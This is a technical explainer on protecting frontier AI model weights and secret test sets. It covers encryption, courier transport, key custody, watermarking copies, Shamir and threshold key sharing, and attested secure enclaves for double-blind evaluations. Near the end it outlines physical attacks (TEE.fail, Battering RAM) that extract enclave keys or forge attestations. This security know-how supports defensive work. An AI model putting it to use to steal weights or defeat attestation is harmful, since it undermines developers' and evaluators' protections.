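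For a secret model, the readable header is a more serious drawback. It lists the name and shape of every tensor, from which a competitor could work out the number of layers, their width and the total number of parameters. A developer should therefore encrypt the whole file of an unreleased model, including the header, in chunks before sending it. CryptoTensors would be more useful after delivery, when it could keep the weights encrypted on the evaluator's disks.

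The format also lets developers encrypt only some of the tensors, which is faster. For the 8-billion-parameter model, encrypting a random 10% of them made saving the model only about 5% slower. Zhu and colleagues suggest partial encryption for models with only a few proprietary parts. It would be a poor choice for a frontier model, because a thief would get the other 90% and might be able to retrain the missing parts.

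The evaluator's own software checks some of the rules in the header, so an evaluator could break those rules by editing the software. A remote key server checks the others before releasing the master key. This is much stronger, but Zhu and colleagues assume that the server is trustworthy and leave its protection outside their design. The format does not protect the weights after decryption.

### Networks and couriers

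A two-terabyte file can be sent over a network or carried on a drive. The courier in the table travels for six hours, and copying the file at the drive's speed of one gigabyte per second adds about 33 minutes at each end.

| Method | Time for 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| Network at 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| Network at 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| Network at 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
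| Courier | 7.1 hours |

The courier delivers data about as fast as a network connection of 625 megabits per second. Speed is therefore rarely a good reason to choose one over the other, unless the evaluator's connection is slow or the developer is sending many models at once.

The best reason to use a courier is that the destination has no outside connection. In May 2025, OpenAI brought the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. They arrived in locked metal briefcases with an armed escort, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Vox does not report whether the drives were encrypted or how any keys travelled. An August announcement by Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirms that o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network.

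A courier also leaves no network traffic for an eavesdropper to record and decrypt years later. But customs officers can seize the drive at a border, and someone can copy it if the courier leaves it in a hotel room. In 1946, Britain and the United States restricted the routes for their unencrypted intelligence for similar reasons. Armed guards make theft harder, but encryption costs almost nothing by comparison and still protects the file if the guards fail. A developer should use the same chunks, manifest and wrapped key whether the file travels by courier or over a network.

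A drive from outside can carry malicious software into the receiving laboratory's network, which is otherwise hard to reach, so the laboratory should copy the file through a separate machine that checks it. A drive that has been connected to a classified system usually can't leave the site, so the laboratory has to destroy it there and send the developer a record of the destruction.

For a commercial evaluator with a good connection, the developer can send the file over the network and have a courier deliver a second secret, which the two sides combine with the secret from ML-KEM. For an isolated government site, the developer can send the file and the key with different couriers on different days. In both cases, a thief would have to compromise both deliveries to decrypt the file.

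### Custody of the keys

The developer and the evaluator now hold several keys between them, and each needs to track where its keys are and what they may still be used for. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker, 2020) gives NIST's general guidance, and a draft revision came out for comment in December 2025 (NIST, *Key Management*). The guidance divides a key's life into six states, which are listed in *NIST Standards for Private Key Management* (Keyfactor). The table applies these states to the data key in this transfer.

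| State | What is happening to the data key | What the custody record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | The HSM has generated it, but nobody has used it | Key number, time and the two people present |
| Active | The developer is encrypting chunks | File identifier and the server in use |
| Suspended | Use has stopped while someone investigates, say, a broken seal | The reason, and who may lift the suspension |
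| Deactivated | Encryption is complete, but the evaluator may still decrypt | Every occasion on which the evaluator unwraps the key |
| Compromised | Somebody without permission may have a copy | When each party learned of it, and which files are at risk |
| Destroyed | Both sides have erased every copy, including backups | Time, method and the witnesses' signatures |

A key doesn't have to pass through every state. This one should be active for less than an hour and deactivated throughout the evaluation. The agreement should also set its cryptoperiod, the time for which a key may be used, so that nobody argues about the end date. The record stays on file after the key is destroyed, because an investigator may need it if the model leaks.

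Governments that handle classified keys have stricter routines. In the United States, each organisation with such keys appoints a custodian and a deputy, who receive the material, issue it to users and answer for it. A central office keeps its own record of what each custodian should have. Custodians regularly count their stock and report the result, and both the sender and the recipient sign for every transfer. For top secret keys, two authorised people must be present whenever anyone handles the material, and the safe has two locks so that neither person can open it alone. Two people also witness and sign for the material's destruction.

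The two-person rule is largely a response to John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who sold keys to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985. Walker photographed key lists and put the originals back. The inventory counts stayed correct because an inventory can reveal only missing keys, not copied ones.

Electronic keys are even easier to copy, so counting them means little unless they are held in a hardware security module (HSM) that prevents their export. The developer should wrap the evaluator's key so that it can be unwrapped only in such an HSM, if the two sides can agree on one, and ask for the HSM's log of each use. An unexplained unwrapping in that log would be more informative than a monthly inventory with no discrepancies.

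A small evaluator does not need the full government system. It could name a custodian and a deputy who do not run the tests, require both to take part in generating, loading or destroying a key, and compare records with the developer once a month. Threshold schemes can enforce the two-person requirement mathematically, so it does not depend on people following instructions.

### Marking each recipient's copy

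None of these records will show who leaked a file if the weights appear online. A developer that shares a model with several parties could give each a slightly different copy so it can tell which one leaked. The developer picks a large number of weights and raises or lowers each slightly, using a different secret random pattern for each recipient. After a leak, it subtracts the original weights from the leaked ones and checks whose pattern fits the differences.

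Suppose the developer marks n weights by an amount δ, and a thief tries to hide the mark by adding random noise of typical size σ to every weight. The strength of the match, in standard deviations above what chance would produce, is about

z = δ√n / σ

If the developer marks a million weights and the noise is 100 times larger than the mark, z is still 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. A match that strong would occur by chance less than once in 10²² attempts. A trillion-parameter model has more than enough weights to hold marks too small to affect its answers.

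Recipients can weaken the marks more by cooperating than by adding noise. If ten of them average their copies, each mark shrinks to a tenth of its size and z falls from 10 to 1, which is too weak to count as evidence. The developer could bring z back to 10 by marking 100 million weights. A thief can also rearrange a model's internal units without changing its answers, and the developer would have to undo this before comparing the weights. If the thief trains a new model on the stolen one's answers, the new weights won't contain the pattern. Some marks instead make the model give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. The developer can check for these without seeing the weights, but it must be able to find the stolen model and send it prompts.

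Zhu and colleagues point out that marking may help detect a theft but cannot prevent one. It also does not help against a thief who keeps the weights private, as a foreign intelligence agency probably would.

Marking also creates a problem when the parties distrust each other. Every marked copy has a different hash, so the evaluator can no longer check that its file is identical to the one the developer releases. A third party could compare the marked and original weights and sign a statement that they differ only slightly, but this requires trusting the third party with both files.

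The developer also made the marked copy, so a leak could have come from its own servers. A dishonest developer could even leak the copy and blame the evaluator. Cryptographers have designed protocols in which only the recipient sees the finished marked copy, but these would be cumbersome for a 2-terabyte file. Unless the parties use such a protocol, their contract should treat a match as grounds for investigating both of them.

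## How can control of one key be divided among several parties?

A computer can divide a key into shares so that nobody can use the key until enough of the parties holding shares cooperate. This mathematically enforces the kind of two-person rule that governments apply to their most sensitive keys.

The simplest method uses XOR. To split a 256-bit key K among three parties, a computer generates two random 256-bit strings, S₁ and S₂, and calculates S₃ = K ⊕ S₁ ⊕ S₂. XORing all three shares gives K again. Any two shares reveal nothing about K, because the missing share hides it like a one-time pad. The method works for any number of parties, but recovering the key requires every share, so losing one makes the key unrecoverable.

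### Shamir's scheme

Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's solution gives each scientist a single number. In this threshold scheme, any k of n parties can rebuild a secret from their numbers, but k − 1 of them learn nothing about it.

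The computer hides the secret s in a polynomial whose other coefficients are random:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

The prime p must be larger than both the secret and n. Party i receives the value f(i). It takes k points to fix a polynomial of degree k − 1, so k parties can work out f and read off the secret, f(0).

Suppose a developer, an evaluator and a neutral custodian want a 2-of-3 split of the secret 5, with arithmetic modulo 17. If the random coefficient is 3, then f(x) = 5 + 3x. The developer gets f(1) = 8, the evaluator f(2) = 11 and the custodian f(3) = 14. Any two of them can work out the line from their shares and recover the secret, f(0) = 5.

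| Who cooperates | Calculation (mod 17) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and evaluator | 2 × 8 − 11 | 5 |
| Developer and custodian | (3 × 8 − 14) ÷ 2 | 5 |
| Evaluator and custodian | 3 × 11 − 2 × 14 | 5 |

From its own share, the developer knows only that s + a₁ = 8. The secret could be 0 with a coefficient of 8, 1 with a coefficient of 7, and so on. All 17 possible secrets are equally likely, so more computing power would not help. For a real 256-bit key, p is slightly larger than 2²⁵⁶ and each share is about as long as the key, so it fits easily on a smartcard.

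Shamir recommended the scheme for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests". With a k-of-n split, any k parties can recover the secret and any n − k + 1 can block recovery. A 3-of-5 split still works after two shares are destroyed, and a thief who steals two of the remaining three learns nothing about the secret.

### False shares and dishonest dealers

The basic scheme assumes that everyone is honest, including the dealer, who creates the shares. Suppose the developer and the evaluator pool their shares, but the developer reports 9 instead of 8. The calculation gives 2 × 9 − 11 = 7, so the evaluator ends up with the wrong key. The developer knows that adding 1 to its share added 2 to the result, so it subtracts 2 and gets the right key. With authenticated encryption, the evaluator could tell that the key was wrong, but not why.

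A dishonest dealer could hand out the shares 8, 11 and 13. The developer and the evaluator would still recover 5, but the evaluator and the custodian would get 7. The custodian might not find out until its share was needed.

Verifiable secret sharing prevents both tricks. The dealer publishes a commitment to each coefficient, a value that fixes the number without revealing it. In a method that Paul Feldman published in 1987, the dealer raises a public number to the power of each coefficient. In this example the public number can be 8, with arithmetic modulo 103, because the powers of 8 then repeat every 17 steps. The dealer publishes 8⁵ = 14 and 8³ = 100. The evaluator checks its share of 11 by comparing two results:

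8¹¹ = 23 and 14 × 100² = 23 (mod 103)

They match because 8 to the power (5 + 3 × 2) equals 8⁵ × (8³)². A share of 12 would have given 81. Everyone can run the same check on the shares that other parties submit later, and so identify anyone who submits a false one.

With realistic numbers, an ordinary computer cannot recover the coefficient from its commitment, but a large quantum computer could. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, warn that an elliptic-curve commitment to an AES-256 key would expose the key to quantum attack, even though AES-256 is considered safe. Torben Pedersen's 1991 version mixes a second random number into each commitment, so the commitment reveals nothing about the key, even to a quantum computer. Parties protecting a test set for 20 years should use a scheme like Pedersen's.

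### A key that nobody has seen

Verifiable sharing does not stop the dealer from keeping a copy of the key. This matters a great deal when one key protects files from several parties, but hardly at all when the dealer is a developer splitting the key to its own weights, which it already has.

Distributed key generation removes the single dealer. Each party chooses its own random polynomial, sends every other party a share of it, and keeps one share for itself. It then adds that share to the ones it has received. The table again uses arithmetic modulo 17.

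| Polynomial chosen by | Polynomial | Developer's share | Evaluator's share | Custodian's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 4 + 9x | 13 | 5 | 14 |
| Evaluator | 7 + 2x | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Custodian | 11 + 9x | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 5 + 3x | 8 | 11 | 14 |

The parties now hold the same shares as before, but nobody has calculated the 5. The key is unpredictable as long as one party chose its polynomial at random and the others could not adjust theirs in response. To prevent such adjustments, each party can publish a hash of its commitments before anyone reveals them. Published protocols for this step have proved insecure, so the parties should choose one that other cryptographers have examined closely.

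### Decrypting without rebuilding the key

If the parties combine their shares on one computer, that computer briefly holds the whole key, and whoever controls the computer can copy the key. Threshold decryption avoids this for the private key of a public-key system.

Suppose the private key is 5 and the public key is 8⁵ = 14, modulo 103. A sender picks a random number, say 4, transmits 8⁴ = 79 and uses 14⁴ = 100 as the shared secret. Someone with the private key would calculate 79⁵ = 100. The developer and the evaluator can do it without revealing their shares to each other. The developer calculates 79⁸ = 66, the evaluator calculates 79¹¹ = 93, and they combine the results:

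66² ÷ 93 = 100 (mod 103)

This works because 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. They have recovered the secret for one message, but neither knows the private key, so they will have to cooperate again for the next message, and either can refuse. NIST's call accepts schemes in which a malicious party can halt the process, as long as that party cannot learn the key.

The example is a tiny version of a system that a quantum computer could break. Dividing an ML-KEM private key is harder, because the full procedure includes hashing, which takes a lot of computation when done on shares. Brandão and Peralta describe threshold versions of NIST's complete key-establishment standards as probably impractical, and concentrate on the encryption step inside ML-KEM. In an abstract posted by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025), Valerio Cini, Russell Lai and Ivy Woo report that existing lattice-based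 schemes have other drawbacks. In some, the partial results grow quickly with the number of parties, though this would probably be tolerable with three. Others are proven secure only against weakened attackers, which is more worrying when the shareholders distrust each other.

Standards for dividing control of a key will take some time. By October 2026, NIST had collected 60 preliminary proposals, including several for quantum-resistant decryption, but had not yet confirmed deadlines for full submissions. One proposal divides the signing key of HAWK, a signature scheme that its designers had already withdrawn.

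In a simpler method that uses approved algorithms, the developer splits the data key with Shamir's scheme and wraps each share for a different holder's ML-KEM public key. The holders later unwrap their shares and send them over encrypted links to the machine that will decrypt the weights. That machine will hold the whole data key, but it will also hold the decrypted weights. Keeping the data key divided during decryption would be very slow, because the parties would have to jointly process each of the 125 billion AES blocks in a 2-terabyte file.

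### Renewing the shares

A thief might steal the developer's share in January and the evaluator's in June. The parties can defend against this by replacing all the shares without changing the key. In the 2-of-3 example, they add a random polynomial whose constant term is zero, such as 6x. The new polynomial is 5 + 9x, and the shares become 14, 6 and 15. A thief who combines the developer's old 8 with the evaluator's new 6 gets 2 × 8 − 6 = 10 instead of the key, 5.

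Renewal doesn't change the encrypted files, so it is easy enough to do every month. However, the holders have to destroy their old shares, because any two who keep them can still rebuild the key. If an evaluator leaves the arrangement, the developer and the custodian can renew without it, which makes the evaluator's old share useless on its own. Renewal doesn't protect the files once somebody has obtained the key itself.

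### Quorums in hardware

Most organisations that divide control of a key use a hardware security module (HSM). The device stores the whole key and does not use it until enough officers have presented their smartcards. This is weaker in principle than threshold decryption, because a flaw in the device could let someone use the key without any officer's approval. But HSMs are commercially available today and work with ordinary algorithms.

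The key at the top of the internet's domain name system is a good example. Its signatures let computers check that the system's address records are genuine. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside officers to activate the HSM and stay while it is running. None may be affiliated with PTI, which operates the key, or with ICANN or Verisign, the other organisations most involved. Seven outsiders each hold a share of a second key, which encrypts the backups. Five shares are needed to reconstruct this key, and no person or organisation may ever hold all of it.

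PTI checks once a year that each shareholder still has a share, and its policy calls for recovery plans for lost shares. If couriers lose the chain of custody for a new key, PTI must treat it as compromised and never put it into use. The policy also publishes one PIN, 11223344, for every smartcard, so security depends on who has the cards and who is in the room.

An AI exchange would differ from PTI's arrangement in two respects. PTI can recruit officers with no stake in the outcome, whereas a developer and an evaluator would each want a share of the key because the outcome affects them. Misuse of a signing key also produces signatures that others may notice, but secretly decrypting model weights leaves no public trace, so the parties would need the HSM's logs to detect it.

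### A developer, an evaluator and a custodian

Suppose the evaluator already has the encrypted weights and the parties must decide who controls the key. They could give it to a custodian, such as a bank, a law firm or a specialist company, that both sides trust to follow written instructions.

| Split | Who can block access | Who can open the file together | If one share is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
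| 2-of-2, without a custodian | Either party | Developer and evaluator | The key is lost |
| 2-of-3 | Any two parties | Any two parties, including evaluator and custodian without the developer | The other two can still open the file and issue new shares |
| 3-of-3 | Any one party | Only all three | The key is lost |

If decryption requires every party's share of the key, one party, such as a busy evaluator, could make the data unrecoverable by losing theirs. The IACR, an association of cryptographers, divided the decryption key for its 2025 leadership election among three trustees and required all three shares, so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes. One trustee irretrievably lost his share, and the association had to annul the result, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The month-long vote was meant to fill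 seven positions, heise online's *WTF* reported. For the rerun, the association required only two of the three shares and wrote clearer instructions for trustees, according to Graham Turner of the news site DIGIT.

Losing a key is serious when it protects files with no other copy, such as sealed results that the parties agreed to open only after a model's release. It is much less serious when the key protects a copy of a model, because the developer can encrypt the original again in under an hour.

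For weights, the bigger problem with 2-of-3 is that the custodian and the evaluator can together open the file against the developer's wishes. Giving the developer an extra share and raising the threshold to three would prevent this. Shamir describes a similar arrangement in which a company gives its president three shares, each vice-president two and other executives one, and requires three shares to sign a cheque. If the developer held two shares and the others one each, every decryption would need the developer's agreement. Either of the others could supply the third share, so decryption would still be possible if one of them lost theirs. For the evaluator's secret test set, the evaluator should hold the two shares instead.

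Sometimes the parties want to ensure that the file can be opened even if the developer objects. A government might insist on being able to examine a model after a serious accident, or a customer might want access if the developer goes bankrupt. They can use key escrow, in which a third party holds a key, or part of one, and releases it under agreed conditions. A 2-of-3 split with a custodian is one way to do this.

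Escrow has a poor reputation, largely because of the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed for encrypted telephones in 1993. Each chip's key was the XOR of two components, one held by NIST and the other by the Treasury Department, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that users could forge the data that investigators needed to identify the right key. Only a 16-bit checksum protected that data, so about 65,000 attempts were enough. Splitting a key does not help if the parties cannot be sure that it is the one being used, so a custodian should take part in a trial decryption at the start.

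### Proposals to split custody of AI weights

No AI company or government is publicly known to have divided control of a frontier model's weights among rivals. The existing ideas are proposals.

The most ambitious proposal is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which sketches a joint project to build AI that could do essentially all economically useful human tasks. "If technically feasible", the project would encrypt the AI's weights and distribute parts to the founding members, and two-thirds of the members would have to agree before the weights could be decrypted. This is meant to stop the United States from taking the model for itself. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests Shamir's scheme as one method in a footnote. In another footnote, the author says they have become more hesitant about whether such a project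 is desirable.

The proposal lists nine founding countries, so six would have to agree to open the weights, and any four could block it. The United States would have 52% of the project's votes, but with one share per country it could not open the weights or block the others alone. The countries should divide the key rather than the model, because a Shamir share is as large as the secret, and dividing the model would require each country to store 2 terabytes.

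Dividing the key is easy enough, but half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, where the model would have to run, and that is a harder problem. Forethought also proposes kill switches that leaders of every founding country could use, but these would not erase a copy that somebody had already taken elsewhere.

*Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposes keeping the model divided while it runs, with each party holding some of the layers. One party runs the first layer and sends its output to the other, which runs the rest, so both must take part in every answer. Unlike a share of a key, however, part of a model reveals a lot about the whole, and someone with most of the layers can retrain the missing ones.

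Martic and colleagues measured the protection as the computation needed for that retraining divided by the computation used in the original training. A value of 1 would mean that the stolen layers saved the thief no computation. They removed layers from image classifiers and game-playing agents, then retrained the models. The protection depended on the type and position of the missing parameters, and little on their number. Networks with residual connections, which let information skip past layers, were easier to complete than those without. This is discouraging because today's large language models use such connections throughout. The results are upper limits on the protection, since a thief may know a faster way to retrain.

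Secure multiparty computation protects the weights much better. The parties split every number in the model into shares and calculate on the shares, so no machine ever has access to the weights. Martic and colleagues estimated in 2018 that this takes more than 24 times the normal computation, plus over 16 bytes of communication per multiplication. A model that used a trillion parameters for each token would need at least a trillion multiplications, and so at least 16 terabytes of traffic. Sending that much data at 10 gigabits per second would take about three and a half hours per token. Newer protocols handle whole matrices at once and send far less, but they are still too slow for thorough testing of a frontier model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists model splitting, multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption as possible routes to shared control, and calls for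 working demonstrations.

### After the weights are decrypted

In the practical schemes, the parties holding key shares control only decryption. Suppose all three parties approve a week of testing in ordinary memory on the evaluator's server, and the developer withdraws its consent the next day. Any decrypted copy an administrator has already made will still work. Requiring daily approval would not help either, because the administrator would no longer need the key.

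The parties can reduce this risk by running the model in the custodian's building and requiring two organisations to approve every administrator login. They would then depend on the custodian's staff and locks as well as on the threshold. Alternatively, the holders of the key shares could release them only to a secure enclave, whose memory the server's administrator cannot read.

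## Can a key be released only to a machine that both sides have checked?

A developer and an evaluator can test a model without showing each other the weights or the test set if both send their data to a secure enclave. Before sending anything, each side gets the hardware's attestation, a signed report of the software the enclave is running. If the report matches the software they agreed on, each side releases its data key to the enclave. The enclave decrypts the weights and the test set, runs the test and sends out only the results.

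Recent Intel and AMD server processors can run a whole virtual machine as an enclave. Intel calls this feature TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. The processor generates a new memory key each time an enclave starts and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in RAM, but the cloud host can still switch the enclave off.

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the enclave has to include those too. NVIDIA's H100 and later chips have a matching protected mode, and data travels encrypted between the main processor and the GPU. The GPU produces its own attestation, so the parties have to check both chips. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system that combines the two checks.

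### From root key to shutdown

Suppose the developer has encrypted its weights with one data key and the evaluator has encrypted its test set with another. They could release the two keys as follows.

1. During manufacture, the chip maker burns secret numbers into the processor, which derives a private signing key from them. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can recognise a signature from a genuine chip.
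2. The enclave starts. Each layer of software, from the firmware up to the testing program, hashes the next layer before handing over control. These hashes are the enclave's measurements.
3. The enclave generates a fresh KEM key pair and keeps the private key in its protected memory.
4. Each party sends the enclave a nonce, in this case a random number that it has never used before.
5. The chip signs a report containing the measurements, the nonce and the enclave's new public key.
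6. Each party checks the signature, the certificate, the nonce and the firmware version, and compares the measurements with the values it expects.
7. Each party reviews the code that will handle its file, and approves it.
8. Each party wraps its data key for the enclave's public key. The enclave unwraps both keys and decrypts the two files.
9. The enclave runs the approved test, sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down. The processor discards the memory key, which makes anything left in RAM unreadable.

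The measurements usually form a chain. The chip starts with a register m set to zero and updates it for each layer:

m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(layer))

If someone alters, skips or reorders a layer, the final value changes. Software that loads later cannot restore the expected value, because it would have to find an input that hashes to it.

The nonce stops a dishonest host from replaying a report it saved before it replaced the software. If the report didn't include the enclave's public key, the host could send the developer a genuine enclave report with the host's own public key, and the developer would wrap the data key for the host.

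A key server can perform these checks automatically. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes an arrangement in which the model owner's key reaches the enclave only after attestation succeeds. If several parties hold shares of a key, each can run its own check before releasing its share, so a host would have to deceive enough of them to reach the threshold.

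### Reproducible builds

A matching measurement shows only that the enclave is running a particular piece of software. To learn what that software does, the evaluator can read the source code, compile it and check that the hash of the result matches the measurement. But compilers often insert timestamps or process files in a varying order, so two people who compile the same code may get different hashes.

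A reproducible build removes those variations, so everyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same file. The evaluator can then work out the expected measurement or ask an expert it trusts to do so. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that one honest person can expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch.

Chip makers keep the processor's lowest-level firmware secret, so nobody else can rebuild it. The parties have to trust the maker for that layer, but they can refuse any version below an agreed minimum. Every customer with the same hardware gets the same firmware, which makes it hard for a host to target one victim with a special version.

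Approved software can still be unsafe. If it accepts remote logins, an administrator could change the test after both sides have checked the measurements. The parties should remove remote login and block every route out of the enclave except the agreed output, though even that output may reveal something about the secret files.

Reviewing the code is harder when the code is secret. The developer may want to hide its inference code, and the evaluator may want to hide its grading method. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party redact parts of its program while the enclave verifies that the redacted parts call only functions on an approved list. The list would include matrix multiplication but not opening a network connection. The evaluator could then be fairly confident that the developer's hidden code was not sending the evaluator's questions anywhere, without learning how the model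 works.

### The evaluator's secrets

Evaluators have good reason to worry that models will be trained on their questions. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked benchmark data. Other work they cite found that this contamination inflates scores more in larger models.

Most developers that promised not to log the evaluator's questions would probably keep the promise. But an engineer could accidentally break it by turning on a debugging log, and the evaluator would have no way of knowing. The evaluator could avoid this problem by running the model on its own computers, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights for this purpose.

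A simpler solution is to use each question once and assume that the developer has seen it. This works when questions are easy to write, but not for a classified test, which a government might not want to reveal even once, or for a test that has to stay the same for years so that people can compare models. Secrecy also has a drawback, because a developer that never sees the questions cannot point out that some are ambiguous or have the wrong answer.

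### A rehearsal in 2024

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the procedure in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a rehearsal with no real secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of its own, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions. The enclave ran on an H100 and an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud.

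Each side first gave the other a mock version of its file, in the right format but with invented contents, so that a researcher could write and try out the test code. Both organisations then reviewed and approved the code, and the enclave ran it. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. The participants spent 71 seconds of that, about 4%, waiting for the machine to transfer the files, run the test and return the results.

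In the pilot, the researcher could see the model's full architecture. Some participants found the technical detail overwhelming and wanted something like the padlock that web browsers show for a secure connection. If real weights were at stake, lawyers and security staff would presumably need far longer than half an hour.

### The Gemini tests

In 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners reported the first tests with real secrets on both sides. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran one test with questions about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and judged the answers. The questions came from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI safety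 institute ran another test with its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

Both tests used OpenMined's PySyft software in Google's cloud, on a machine with an Intel TDX processor and a single H100. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

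Trask and colleagues are open about the gaps in this protection:

- Parts of Gemini's code were proprietary, and rewriting them with open components would have taken too much engineering. Nobody outside Google could inspect all the code or check it against an approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- The operating system's source was open and Google published the expected measurements, but outsiders could not reproduce the builds, because each build includes a private signing key.
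- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe as long as the cloud host and the chip maker do not collude against the user. In these tests, Google was both the cloud host and the model's owner. The enclave protected Google well against the evaluators, but the evaluators still had to trust Google on several points. There is no sign that Google abused that trust, and the setup would have prevented an ordinary logging accident. A test in another company's cloud, with reproducible software and a report checked directly against Intel's certificates, would have been much stronger evidence that the questions stayed secret.

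The participants published no benchmark scores, so their paper is evidence that the procedure works but not evidence of how safe Gemini is. They also did not measure how much the enclave slowed the model down, and their figure of less than 5% comes from NVIDIA in 2023.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 2 terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model would fill 25 of them, and running the model would take more memory still. Testing a model that size would mean attesting a whole cluster, and the timing of messages between the GPUs might reveal details of the model's design.

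### Attestable Audits

A passing score is of little use to customers who cannot tell whether they are getting the model that passed. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends attestation to cover this check, using three enclaves in turn.

The developer can first load its full model into an enclave that converts it to a more compact number format. The enclave signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the converted version. An evaluator can then check where a converted model came from without having the original weights.

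For the audit, the developer and the auditor send their encrypted files to a fresh enclave. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Anyone can read the statement in a public log, but the hashes do not reveal the files.

Customers later send their prompts to a third enclave, which loads a model only if its hash matches the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model and its score. If the model does something the audit should have caught, the customer can take the statement to a regulator as evidence.

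Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. The prototype was very slow because these enclaves could not use a GPU.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, no GPU | 1.84 | $5.80 |
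| Ordinary processor, same number of cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Ordinary processor, same hourly price | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| Ordinary GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. By the prices Schnabl and colleagues give, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. They report an overhead of 21.7 times, but that figure compares the ordinary processor with the GPU. The enclave's protection slowed the model by only about 10%. Most of the extra cost came from running without a GPU, and some from having to rent a larger machine.

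Compressing the model also lowered its accuracy on the general-knowledge benchmark from 58.9% to 51.4%. An auditor who tests a compressed version because the full model does not fit in the enclave may therefore understate what the full model can do.

### The cost of GPU enclaves

Enclaves with GPUs have since made most of that overhead unnecessary. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave of eight H200 GPUs. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports the results for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave and so has an interest in the outcome. Ordinary use was 6.7% slower than on the same machine without protection. When Pour Demain also recorded the model's activations, the slowdown rose to 33–38%.

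The GPU's own calculations run at almost full speed. The delay comes from encrypting the traffic between the GPU and the CPU. Normally the GPU can replay a recorded sequence of hundreds of operations after a single instruction from the CPU. The tool that copies out activations requires the CPU to issue each operation separately, so the machine has to encrypt traffic far more often.

The tool is slow even without an enclave. In one set of timings, a task that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds with the tool and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and the enclave. An evaluator who wants to look inside a model would therefore gain more from a faster tool than from a faster enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma think the tool could keep the recorded sequences for every layer it is not examining.

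Faster GPUs make the encrypted link a bigger bottleneck. Phala, another enclave company, reported in June 2026 that enclave mode slowed dense models by 13–22% on NVIDIA's newer B300. Loading a 120-billion-parameter model took almost five minutes with the default software. These delays hardly matter for an evaluation that already takes weeks to negotiate, though they would be a nuisance for a company serving millions of customers.

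### Attacks that need access to the server

Security is a bigger concern than speed. In the autumn of 2025, academics published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that extract secrets from enclaves. All three require physical access to the server. WireTap broke an older type of Intel enclave, and Battering RAM worked against Intel and AMD. TEE.fail affects current machines, including those using TDX and SEV-SNP, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. TEE.fail also exposed keys that let an attacker pass NVIDIA's GPU attestation without using a protected GPU.

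The equipment for TEE.fail costs less than $1,000, and the equipment for Battering RAM costs less than €50. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says that data-centre maintenance staff would have enough access to carry out the attack, and that it leaves no trace. The equipment is within the budget of an amateur on RAND's scale of attackers, but an amateur would lack the skill and access.

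For key release, a stolen attestation key is worse than a leak from one enclave, because whoever has the stolen key can sign a report for an enclave that does not exist. The signature, the nonce and the measurements would all look right, so the developer would wrap its data key for an ordinary computer that could be anywhere.

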